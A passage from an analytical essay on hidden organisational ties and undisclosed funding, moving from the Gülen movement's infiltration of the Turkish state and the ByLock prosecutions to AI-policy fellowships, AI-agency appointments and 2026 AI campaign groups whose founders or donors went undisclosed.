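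Prosecutors then put many of the country's most senior officers on trial for supposed plots. Peer's *Turkey* says that Gülen's organisation played a very important role in these cases, many of which later turned out to be phony. Hanefi Avcı, a police chief who had once been close to the movement and sent his children to one of its schools, published a book in 2010 that accused it of infiltrating the police and manipulating the trials. Police arrested him soon afterwards on a charge of leaking information to a far-left group. The governing party had little reason to take his warning seriously while the trials were weakening its opponents.

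The alliance ended in December 2013, when police and prosecutors linked to the movement raided dozens of homes in a corruption inquiry that reached Erdoğan's family and inner circle. Erdoğan, who had accepted the movement's hidden influence for a decade, called the inquiry a coup attempt and dismissed thousands of people from the police and judiciary. According to the Middle East Institute's *Unpacking Turkey's Failed Coup*, he soon admitted that the earlier cases against many military officers had been fabricated.

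Leaked recordings gave his complaint some support. In one, described in The New York Review of Books, Gülen and a lieutenant discuss whether three "friends" in senior posts at the banking regulator would protect Bank Asya from investigation. The three lost their jobs shortly after the leak.

The corruption allegations could have been true whatever the investigators' motives, but their suspected loyalties made it easy for Erdoğan to dismiss the evidence as part of a conspiracy. As with the CIA's student groups, outsiders could not tell which work the hidden connection had influenced.

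### The coup attempt

On the night of 15 July 2016, more than 8,000 military personnel took part in an attempt to seize power. They bombed the parliament building, attacked the hotel where Erdoğan was staying and took the chief of the general staff hostage. The government blamed Gülen the next day.

Gülen denied any part in the coup attempt, and his movement still does. The Alliance for Shared Values, the movement's American umbrella group, published a rebuttal, *The Failed Military Coup in Turkey* (2016), in which it offered what it called a more plausible account and accused Erdoğan of a pattern of power grabs. The group's director and a British colleague answered questions in public before the UK Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee that November.

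The committee reported in March 2017 that some individual Gülenists seemed to have been involved in the coup attempt. It called the evidence "mostly anecdotal or circumstantial" and inconclusive about the organisation as a whole and its leaders. Each side claimed the report as a victory. Daily Sabah, a pro-government Turkish newspaper that uses the state's name for the movement, FETÖ, took the headline of *UK politicians say FETÖ behind coup attempt 'without any question'* (2017) from the former foreign secretary Jack Straw. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, an outlet sympathetic to the movement, declared in the headline of *British Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee* that Gülen was not responsible.

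Other Western assessments were also sceptical. Gotev reports in *UK Clears Gulenists Of Turkey's 'Coup' Accusations* that the EU's intelligence centre thought the plotters included a wide range of Erdoğan's opponents. Turkish courts have since ruled that the movement was an armed terrorist organisation. Some of Gülen's followers in the army probably took part, but the public evidence that he ordered the coup is much weaker.

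Even members with responsible positions may not have known about the coup in advance. Y.B., who looked after the eleven judges, said he had not known a coup was coming and had only received prayers to recite that week through ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. His mention of ByLock is doubtful, because reports used in Turkish trials say the app had closed early that year.

### The purge

In a single decree that September, the government dismissed 50,875 civil servants. Of these, 28,163 worked for the education ministry, mostly as teachers. An earlier decree had closed 104 foundations, 1,125 associations and 19 trade unions. Police detained about 511,000 people over alleged links to the movement between 2016 and 2019. The Stockholm Center for Freedom cites domestic estimates that courts have convicted more than 100,000 people.

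Officials had no membership list, so they looked for traces a member might have left, such as a deposit at Bank Asya, membership of a union, a job at a tutoring centre and, above all, use of the ByLock app. Turkey's intelligence agency had obtained data from the app's server in Lithuania in early 2016, and the authorities identified about 100,000 users.

One of these alleged users was Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a public school teacher in Kayseri and the applicant in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). The authorities suspended him a week after the coup attempt. An anonymous caller later told the police that he was a member of the movement, and a police report listed him as a ByLock user. He had also belonged to a teachers' union and an association that the government had since closed. His account at Bank Asya had received 3,110 lira, then about €1,020,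 shortly after Gülen allegedly asked followers to support the bank.

Yalçınkaya said he had never heard of the messaging app ByLock and had opened the bank account to receive his pay for a school project run with the education ministry. The Turkish courts convicted him of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. They treated use of the app as sufficient proof of membership, regardless of what a user had written or to whom, and did not give him the raw data that might have helped him challenge this evidence.

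The Strasbourg court accepted that ByLock was not an ordinary app and that using it could suggest some connection with the movement, but it did not decide whether the applicant had used it. But under Turkish law, a person was guilty of membership only if they knew of the organisation's violent aims and intended to further them. Turkey's Court of Cassation had divided the movement into seven layers and said that people in the lowest two might not know those aims. By treating use of the app as proof of every other element of the crime, the Turkish courts had made it "nearly impossible for the applicant to exonerate himself".

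The court found violations of the right to a fair trial, freedom of association and the rule against punishment without law. It called the problem systemic and said about 8,500 similar applications were pending. Euronews (2023) reported that Turkey's justice minister replied that the court had no right to re-examine evidence that Turkish courts at every level had found sufficient.

### Why innocent people could not clear themselves

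Yalçınkaya's denial could not help him much, because a real member would have denied it too. His habits could not have helped him either. If the movement told cadets to avoid the mosque, an officer who never prayed in public might be secular or might be following instructions. Each precaution that protected members also removed a way for non-members to show that they did not belong.

The movement's legal activities made it harder to tell members from other people. Millions of people had some contact with its schools, newspapers or bank, so many who had only wanted a good tutor or a savings account left the same traces as members. In Blackburn, by contrast, Labour had Militant's own branch minutes and expelled six people.

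An accusation that nobody can disprove is also useful to a government. Britain's Foreign Affairs Committee found in *Repression or recovery?* that Turkey had silenced a broad range of critics by labelling them "Gülenists" or "terrorists" on little evidence. People can lose their jobs over their ties in milder circumstances too. The US government, for example, removed an official over ties to an AI company.

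The Turkish government's best argument is that secret organisations leave little direct evidence, so courts must infer membership from circumstantial evidence. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that they may do so, but held that they must still examine each person's knowledge and intent. The movement's secrecy made mistakes likely, but Turkish officials and judges chose to punish people without that examination.

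Şaban Yasak's case was harder because former members named him as a leader in the student network. *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent* (Yeşil, 2026) reports that a court in Çorum sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison. The evidence included witness statements, a code name, phone records, a job with a company linked to the movement and a deposit of 2,000 lira. The government conceded that none of these acts was illegal in itself, but argued that someone of his rank could have foreseen that the movement had armed cells.

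In May 2026 the Strasbourg court ruled for Yasak, even though it assumed he had done everything the Turkish courts said he had. His known activities had ended in 2014, before anyone attributed violence to the movement, and the Turkish courts had not explained how running student houses showed he knew of a violent plan. The prosecutors' own account made such knowledge less likely, since they said the movement's cells did not know of one another. The dissenting judges thought the majority was doing the national courts' job by reweighing evidence.

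Turkish law offered a defence to members who had honestly misunderstood the organisation. The government pointed out that Yasak had never used it, because he denied having any real role. But to use it, he would have had to admit he belonged and then persuade the court that he knew nothing of the movement's aims. The government also said courts did not accept this defence from people in positions of trust.

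The Strasbourg court found similar violations in the cases of 2,659 more applicants in 2025. By October 2026 Turkish courts had agreed to reopen 1,499 of these cases, according to government figures in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026). More than ten years after the coup attempt, only 24 of the reopened cases had ended in a final acquittal, and the rest were still before trial or appeal courts.

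## AI fellows and AI safety researchers in US government posts, 2022 to 2026

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation worried about AI catastrophe, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and Washington think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that grew out of the foundation's own fellowship programme in 2022. Unlike Gülen's followers in the Turkish state, these fellows were named on their sponsor's website, and the offices where they worked had chosen them. Critics objected to the source of the funding and to how little Congress and the public knew about it.

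### Who may pay for a congressional aide

The House and Senate generally forbid private money for official work, but make an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow whose pay comes mainly from one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. The supervising senator must also report publicly who pays the fellow and how much. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) says members should not give fellows duties that would benefit the sponsor, even indirectly.

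Federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, according to the Office of Personnel Management's guide *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, and federal conflict-of-interest law applies to the borrowed employee. Press accounts of Horizon cite this Act for congressional fellows too. But *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations, does not list House or Senate offices as eligible agencies, so their fellows probably depend on House and Senate rules.

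Congress has enforced those rules poorly. In *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) examined Senate forms filed between 2016 and 2018 and reported that about 14% of the disclosure reports left out who was paying. POGO also checked 230 Senate placements arranged over a decade through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which runs one of the best-known fellowships, and found that only 30% of the fellows had submitted both required forms. One fellow received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society in a year when he worked on an energy bill that the society endorsed.

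The House did not require any public report on fellows' pay. In the Senate, fellowship programmes did not have to disclose their funders, so a senator could fill in the form correctly by naming the programme, without revealing which foundation or company paid for it.

### From Open Philanthropy to Horizon

Open Philanthropy advertised its Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021 on its own website and on the EA Forum, a public forum for effective altruists. In the forum announcement, it said openly that it wanted to build up the community of people working at the intersection of US policy and the foundation's "longtermism-motivated work". It would look for policy skills, some relevant expertise and "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Asked how the programme would differ from the AAAS fellowship and TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress,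 the organisers replied that fellows would have much the same experience. One difference was that Open Philanthropy was "particularly excited" to support people who shared its focus.

The first class of 15 fellows began work in 2022. Two went to the Senate, one to Martin Heinrich's office and one to a Commerce subcommittee. Three joined federal agencies and ten went to think tanks. Open Philanthropy published all their names, their host organisations and the total cost of $2,869,940 on a grant page. The call for the next class offered congressional fellows a stipend of $105,000 and listed "drafting legislation" among their likely tasks.

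The consultants who had run the programme then set up Horizon to take it over. Like the Federalist Society, Horizon helped people build government careers under its own name, but it also paid them while they did the government's work.

### What *Politico* reported

Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found Horizon fellows close to the drafting of AI law. Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were the three main lieutenants on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security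 and State.

Open Philanthropy was also funding the think tanks that advised these offices. It gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million for AI research in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May, and let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend both grants. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had received $97 million in two grants and depended almost entirely on the foundation for money. In September 2023, a RAND researcher and CSET's executive director testified at the same Senate hearing.

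The foundation also had ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its senior officer for AI policy, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Critics feared that licensing would protect these companies from smaller competitors.

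Tim Stretton of POGO told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had a policy interest, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. POGO sponsors congressional fellows itself and makes them agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected mainly to the use of an intermediary. He thought it suggested an attempt to hide the programme's links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies, and called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

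Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, complained instead that the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. Fuller disclosure would not have resolved her complaint, since she objected to the network's priorities and its greater resources.

### The replies

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that the foundation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. He denied that money motivated the foundation or its grantees, and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies more than start-ups. Both men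 pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS also supported fellows in Congress.

Blumenthal's and Heinrich's offices said that the senators made their own policy decisions. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow, whom it had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research.

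The comparison with other fellowships is good evidence against the charge that Horizon had invented a way into Congress. It is a weaker reply to Stretton's objection, because POGO had criticised other sponsors on the same grounds for years. It is harder to say whether Horizon's fellows broke the Senate rule, which refers to a funder's "interest" without limiting it to financial interest. A broad reading could have kept fellows funded by Open Philanthropy from working on AI, but it could also have kept many scientific societies' fellows from working on science policy. Bordelon did not report that an ethics committee had found a breach.

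The rule also depends on whether a fellow's pay comes mainly from one source, and neither Horizon nor its funder supplied the figures needed to tell. Levine declined to say how much the foundation had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, saying the number was "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from the foundation. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. So the couple were still major funders the year Zwetsloot stressed Horizon's independence.

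The statement about screening also omitted the programme's earlier selection criteria. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, that said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer contained this language. The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to share a particular worldview. The 2021 forum announcement is stronger evidence against the denial because it listed alignment with the foundation's longtermist priorities as a selection criterion.

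Horizon may have dropped that criterion when it took over, and people can be interested in catastrophic risk without believing that catastrophe is likely. The first class was also more varied than its critics might have expected. According to Open Philanthropy's biographies, one fellow had been an organiser with Data for Black Lives, a group that later helped hold a congressional briefing on the present harms of AI, and another was working on equity in civic technology. But if Horizon had dropped the criterion, its answer that it does not screen would have been more complete if it had said so.

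### Public, but little noticed

Much of what *Politico* reported was already public. The foundation had named the first fellows and their offices, Horizon's website had biographies of later ones, and the 2021 selection criteria were on the EA Forum, which anyone can read. A legislative aide who searched for Horizon could have found its connection to Open Philanthropy fairly quickly. But few people outside effective altruism read the forum, and someone who met a Senate staffer at a briefing had no particular reason to look up who paid the staffer's salary.

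Other facts, including the foundation's later spending on Horizon and its share of Horizon's budget, were harder or impossible to find. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on AI policy at the White House, told Bordelon that the arrangement was "all kind of hidden". Four days later, in *Fortune*'s AI newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That goes too far, because the programme's funder had published the fellows' names and offices, but critics could fairly complain that Horizon refused to discuss its current funding.

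### The RAND email

A licensing proposal circulated by a RAND scientist came closer to covert influence. On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist whom Bordelon describes as a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. The plan would have required licences to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

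RAND confirmed the email. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that Alstott had wanted the document kept private because it was not yet final. Hiday also said that RAND's guidelines prevented funders from influencing its analysis, and that Open Philanthropy's grants had not affected RAND's recommendations. The first grant arrived in the same month as the email, but this does not show that the foundation asked for the proposal or knew about it.

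People often circulate unfinished drafts in private, and nothing in Bordelon's account suggests that Alstott hid his authorship from the staffers he was trying to persuade. But the request kept other people from seeing a proposal that 40 staffers had already received. A start-up that expected licensing to hurt it, or a civil rights group with other priorities, could not answer arguments it did not know about. The secrecy also gained RAND little in the long run. Alstott testified publicly about AI risks that September, and by October Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had openly recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. *Politico* could still present the policy as part of a quiet campaign.

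### Paul Christiano and the anonymous staff

In 2024 the argument moved from outside-funded fellows to a government appointment. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was preparing to hire Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. A press report claimed that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the appointment because they feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

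The report relied on at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had threatened to leave, so it could have described a broad revolt or two unhappy people. Readers on the EA Forum noticed both omissions. Some thought that an article with sources inside NIST would have said so, while others replied that employees might have wanted to conceal where they worked to avoid being identified.

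Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Christiano the institute's head of AI safety on 16 April 2024. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named him alongside four other new leaders. His association with effective altruism was already known, and people objected to it before he took the post. The reported objections concerned his suspected loyalties and how they might affect the institute's work, so more disclosure alone would not have answered them.

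### Collin Burns's four days

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead it. By then Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

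Burns started the job on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a *Washington Post* report reproduced in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The newspaper's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic.

The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had selected Chris Fall, a scientist who served in the first Trump administration, while Burns was still in the hiring process. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but the *Daily Signal*, its publisher, later changed this.

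In both accounts, the government chose Burns and then replaced him almost at once, but they differ on whether he had really started and who made the decision. The department gave no reason. The *Post*'s explanation is plausible because of the dispute with Anthropic, but it relies on anonymous sources, as did the report of a revolt at NIST.

If the explanation is right, Burns lost his job over his connection to Anthropic. His employment there was public, and the government knew about it when it chose him. His openness could not protect him from officials who objected to the connection itself, but it spared him an accusation of deceit, and the department could thank him publicly when it let him go.

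Fall also left quickly, resigning after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head. Fall's departure shows that turnover at the agency had causes besides ties to Anthropic.

### Horizon after the investigation

The Horizon Institute for Public Service kept growing after the *Politico* report. In a job advertisement in early 2026, it said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing another 35 that year, its largest class. It invited applications until 30 August 2026 for posts starting in 2027. Open Philanthropy's successor no longer runs a technology policy fellowship of its own.

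By late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the White House and at the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to the Washington Examiner. The newspaper noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, but so do many national security conservatives. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, so the article shows a shared interest but not who influenced whom.

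Horizon told the newspaper that it took no policy positions, that its fellows and donors came from across the ideological spectrum, and that host organisations directed the fellows' work. The article also quoted Stretton's 2023 accusation that the AI industry was inserting its staffers into Congress.

Congress still relies on outside programmes for much of its technical help. According to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, 30 of whom had gone on to full-time congressional jobs. It placed another 15 in 2026. Zwetsloot told *Politico* he hoped government offices would one day have enough experts of their own to make such fellowships unnecessary.

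Horizon's money has become harder to trace than it was in 2022, when one foundation published the whole cost of the first class. The grants Horizon received for 2024 included $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings. Both organisations manage giving accounts for other donors, so their names don't show who chose to support Horizon. A Senate disclosure form that names only Horizon would leave out even these two organisations.

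## AI campaign groups that did not show their founders or donors, 2026

In 2026, several groups on both sides of the dispute over AI regulation campaigned for public support without disclosing their founders or funders. Humans First, which held town halls and protests against AI companies, originated in an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI created and funded a child-safety coalition whose website did not mention the company. In the congressional elections, the network that favoured AI safeguards did not disclose the sources of most of its money. Its industry-backed opponent named the donors to its main committee but not those to its nonprofit arm.

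### Humans First

The idea for Humans First came partly from Joe Allen, who covered technology for *War Room*, the podcast of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen began discussing it in the summer of 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit. In January 2026 Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California. CAIS lent it startup money, which it was to repay from later donations.

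Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan movement. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led its left wing, and Amy Kremer, a veteran of the conservative Tea Party protests, led its right wing. Kremer had helped organise the Trump rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the riot.

The group called itself a grassroots organisation. At a town hall in a Manhattan church that month, a reporter for the newsletter Spitfire News asked who funded it, and an organiser answered that CAIS had incubated it. Anyone could therefore learn the group's origin by asking, but the fifty or so New Yorkers who came to talk about chatbots and jobs would not have learned it from the word "grassroots".

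The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the newsletter's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, accused effective altruists of building a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right. Schachtel pointed out that Zhang and Agarwal had not advertised their jobs at CAIS and that the group's website did not name them. He added that its Instagram account had shown almost nobody except staff of organisations close to effective altruism. Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that promotes the Trump administration's approach to AI and does not name its donors. That gives him a motive for the accusation, but he was right about who had incorporated the group. He offered much less support for his claim that the group's real purpose was censorship.

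Kremer rejected the charge in an interview for the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). "We have not taken any money from him," she said of Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Coefficient Giving. "I don't know who he is." She said that Moskovitz had not given money to CAIS for several years, and that Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined.

Kremer's denial is probably accurate about direct gifts. Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving, gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, and nobody has shown that any of it paid for CAIS's loan to Humans First. But the separation was less complete than she suggested. CAIS staff had asked others in AI safety who could lead the conservative wing, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended her. By that summer Humans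 First had not repaid CAIS, and Kremer declined to say how much it owed. The group did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it had no obvious reason to be hostile.

### Real protesters, and a relaunch

Some critics suggested that the protesters were fake. Logan Dobson of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, claimed that protesters in a Humans First photograph were AI-generated, apparently wrongly. A Transformer reporter met more than 30 people protesting in Kenilworth, New Jersey, that summer against a data centre planned by CoreWeave. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Renee Spaziani, a local resident, had helped organise the protest after seeing an advertisement on Facebook. Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for the advertisement, though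 the group had announced a national day of protest and invited local campaigners to sign up.

This is good evidence that the crowd was real and had come for its own reasons. It does not address the other half of the charge, that a few professionals had started the national organisation. Most of the protesters knew little about Humans First beyond its name, and Spaziani learned about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally only that day, from a journalist. Some progressives had already emailed her because they feared that the group stood for things they vehemently opposed. They were worried about its openly conservative politics rather than its ties to CAIS.

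In April, a month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First gave up on being nonpartisan and relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as its chair. She said that left and right talked to their supporters too differently to share a group, and that people in a movement had to trust its leaders. Those reasons were sensible, but Transformer concluded that the accusations had also played a significant role. Critics made them mostly in posts on X and private conversations in Washington, but these critics included the investor Marc Andreessen and others with access to Trump. The group's left wing was supposed to become a separate organisation. McCoy left during the process, and so did Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement.

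Critics continued to object after the relaunch because their complaints were about who had founded and funded the group, which had not changed. Schachtel saw the relaunch as further proof of deception, writing that "you can change the wrapper on a product" but not the ideology of an authentic movement. In June, Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, noticed that Humans First raised money through a progressive fundraising platform. Andreessen called this "concerning".

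Other conservatives disliked the group's aims. Its campaign against data centres offended free-market conservatives, some of whom also distrusted Kremer's populism. Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-backed nonprofit Build American AI, compared her to the officer who led the storming of the Bastille. A full account of the loan would not have won Leamer over, but it might have helped with the many conservatives who were undecided. In May, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter that asked the president to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release.

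### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

OpenAI openly supported the California measure that its coalition was created to promote. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill, written by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, that would have restricted children's use of chatbots. Common Sense then proposed a ballot initiative with similar rules, and OpenAI responded with a weaker one. On 9 January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and Common Sense Media (2026) announced the agreement in a press release with OpenAI's name in the headline. The new measure would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits and stop targeting advertisements at children, according to CalMatters. It dropped Common Sense's proposal to keep minors away from chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

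The coalition's own messages were much less open. The *San Francisco Standard*, a local news outlet, first reported the story on 1 April, and *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026) relays much of its reporting. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the political action committee behind the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition on 8 January, the day before the public announcement. OpenAI was its only funder and had pledged $10 million to the campaign.

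In February the committee's public affairs firms emailed child-safety groups to ask for support. The emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", which was true but incomplete. OpenAI's name appeared only in small print on an attached flyer, where the law required it. Soon afterwards the partners put the ballot initiative on hold and turned to the state legislature. In March the firms wrote again to ask groups to endorse general principles for children's safety, this time without the small print naming OpenAI. The disclosure requirement may have applied only to the ballot campaign, in which case the firms left out OpenAI's name as soon as the law no longer required it.

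The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with 14 member organisations. Neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI. NBC Bay Area, in a report summarised in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, described OpenAI as joining forces with the coalition, implying that the coalition had existed without OpenAI.

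Two of the 14 members resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role. A third first heard about it when the *Standard* called. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and said the emails were "pretty misleading", but stopped short of calling them lies. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate influence on politics at the University of Michigan, looked at the website and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". The emails had also named the offices of state assembly members as collaborators, but those members told the *Standard* that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

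These groups had reason to care whether OpenAI was involved. On the day the coalition launched, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, announced that it and a range of child-safety and civil society groups had asked OpenAI to withdraw the ballot initiative. They argued that it would limit families' ability to sue, at a time when at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations of teenagers. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's involvement in time and declined to join. He wanted parents, advocates and public health experts to decide how to regulate AI, not the companies (Wilkins, *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*). The evidence shows only that OpenAI funded the coalition the nonprofits had joined, although Wilkins's headline describes OpenAI as funding the nonprofits'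 own work.

The principles were vague and fairly uncontroversial, so most members had probably not endorsed anything they disagreed with. But they had unknowingly lent their names to a company, as most members of the CIA-funded student association had lent theirs to the agency. OpenAI did not respond before publication when Gizmodo asked for comment for *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, though it could have pointed out that anyone who followed California politics knew it backed the Act.

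Gizmodo and Zukas suspect a further motive, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs a company that sells an age-verification service. Altman has a conflict of interest, but neither article has evidence that it shaped the measure. Zukas was also writing for the blog of a company that sells virtual private networks, which people can use to get around age checks.

The coalition lost members and some credibility because of the exposure, but OpenAI could still take part in the debate. In August the company wrote to Newsom under its own name about SB 1119, a later bill on children and chatbots, and described its parental controls. The letter suggests that OpenAI could have made its case openly in the spring.

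### How a nonprofit hides a super PAC's donors

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the names. A 501(c)(4), or dark money group, does not have to name its donors.

If a donor gives $1 million to a super PAC, anyone can look up the gift. If the donor instead gives the money to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which passes it to the super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the nonprofit as the source. A voter who sees the resulting advertisement can find out which committee paid for it and which nonprofit funded the committee, but not who gave the nonprofit the money.

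Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, funded three super PACs in the 2026 elections: Jobs and Democracy, which supported Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supported Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First. It was open about its policy goals and its leaders, the former congressmen Brad Carson and Chris Stewart. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections.

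Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* used that condition to work out the size of the hidden contribution. Public First Action had by then passed $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic's money could not be used for this, so at least that much must have come from somebody else, and Public First Action would not say who. A few people, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had given directly to the super PACs and so appeared in the filings.

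The sum has since grown more than fourfold. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that by early November Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First. By the same reasoning, about $24.3 million of election money came from donors other than Anthropic. Anthropic's gifts may still have helped indirectly, because a group that can pay its staff and run issue campaigns with restricted money has more unrestricted money left for elections.

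Public First Action's total income is known mainly from its own statements. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* was published when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, so about $60 million had come from others. Anthropic has since given at least another $20 million, which should put the total past $100 million.

Public First Action told Transformer that its policy is not to comment on donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs, thought the arrangement seemed "pretty standard". Groups of all kinds do use it, and nobody has shown that it broke the law. But Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue and regularly accuses its main opponent of not being forthright. Opponents who want to accuse the group of hypocrisy will not be much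 persuaded by the reasonable reply that secrecy about a dangerous model is worse than secrecy about a donation. Even Transformer, which shares much of the group's outlook, criticised it.

### The opponent that named its donors

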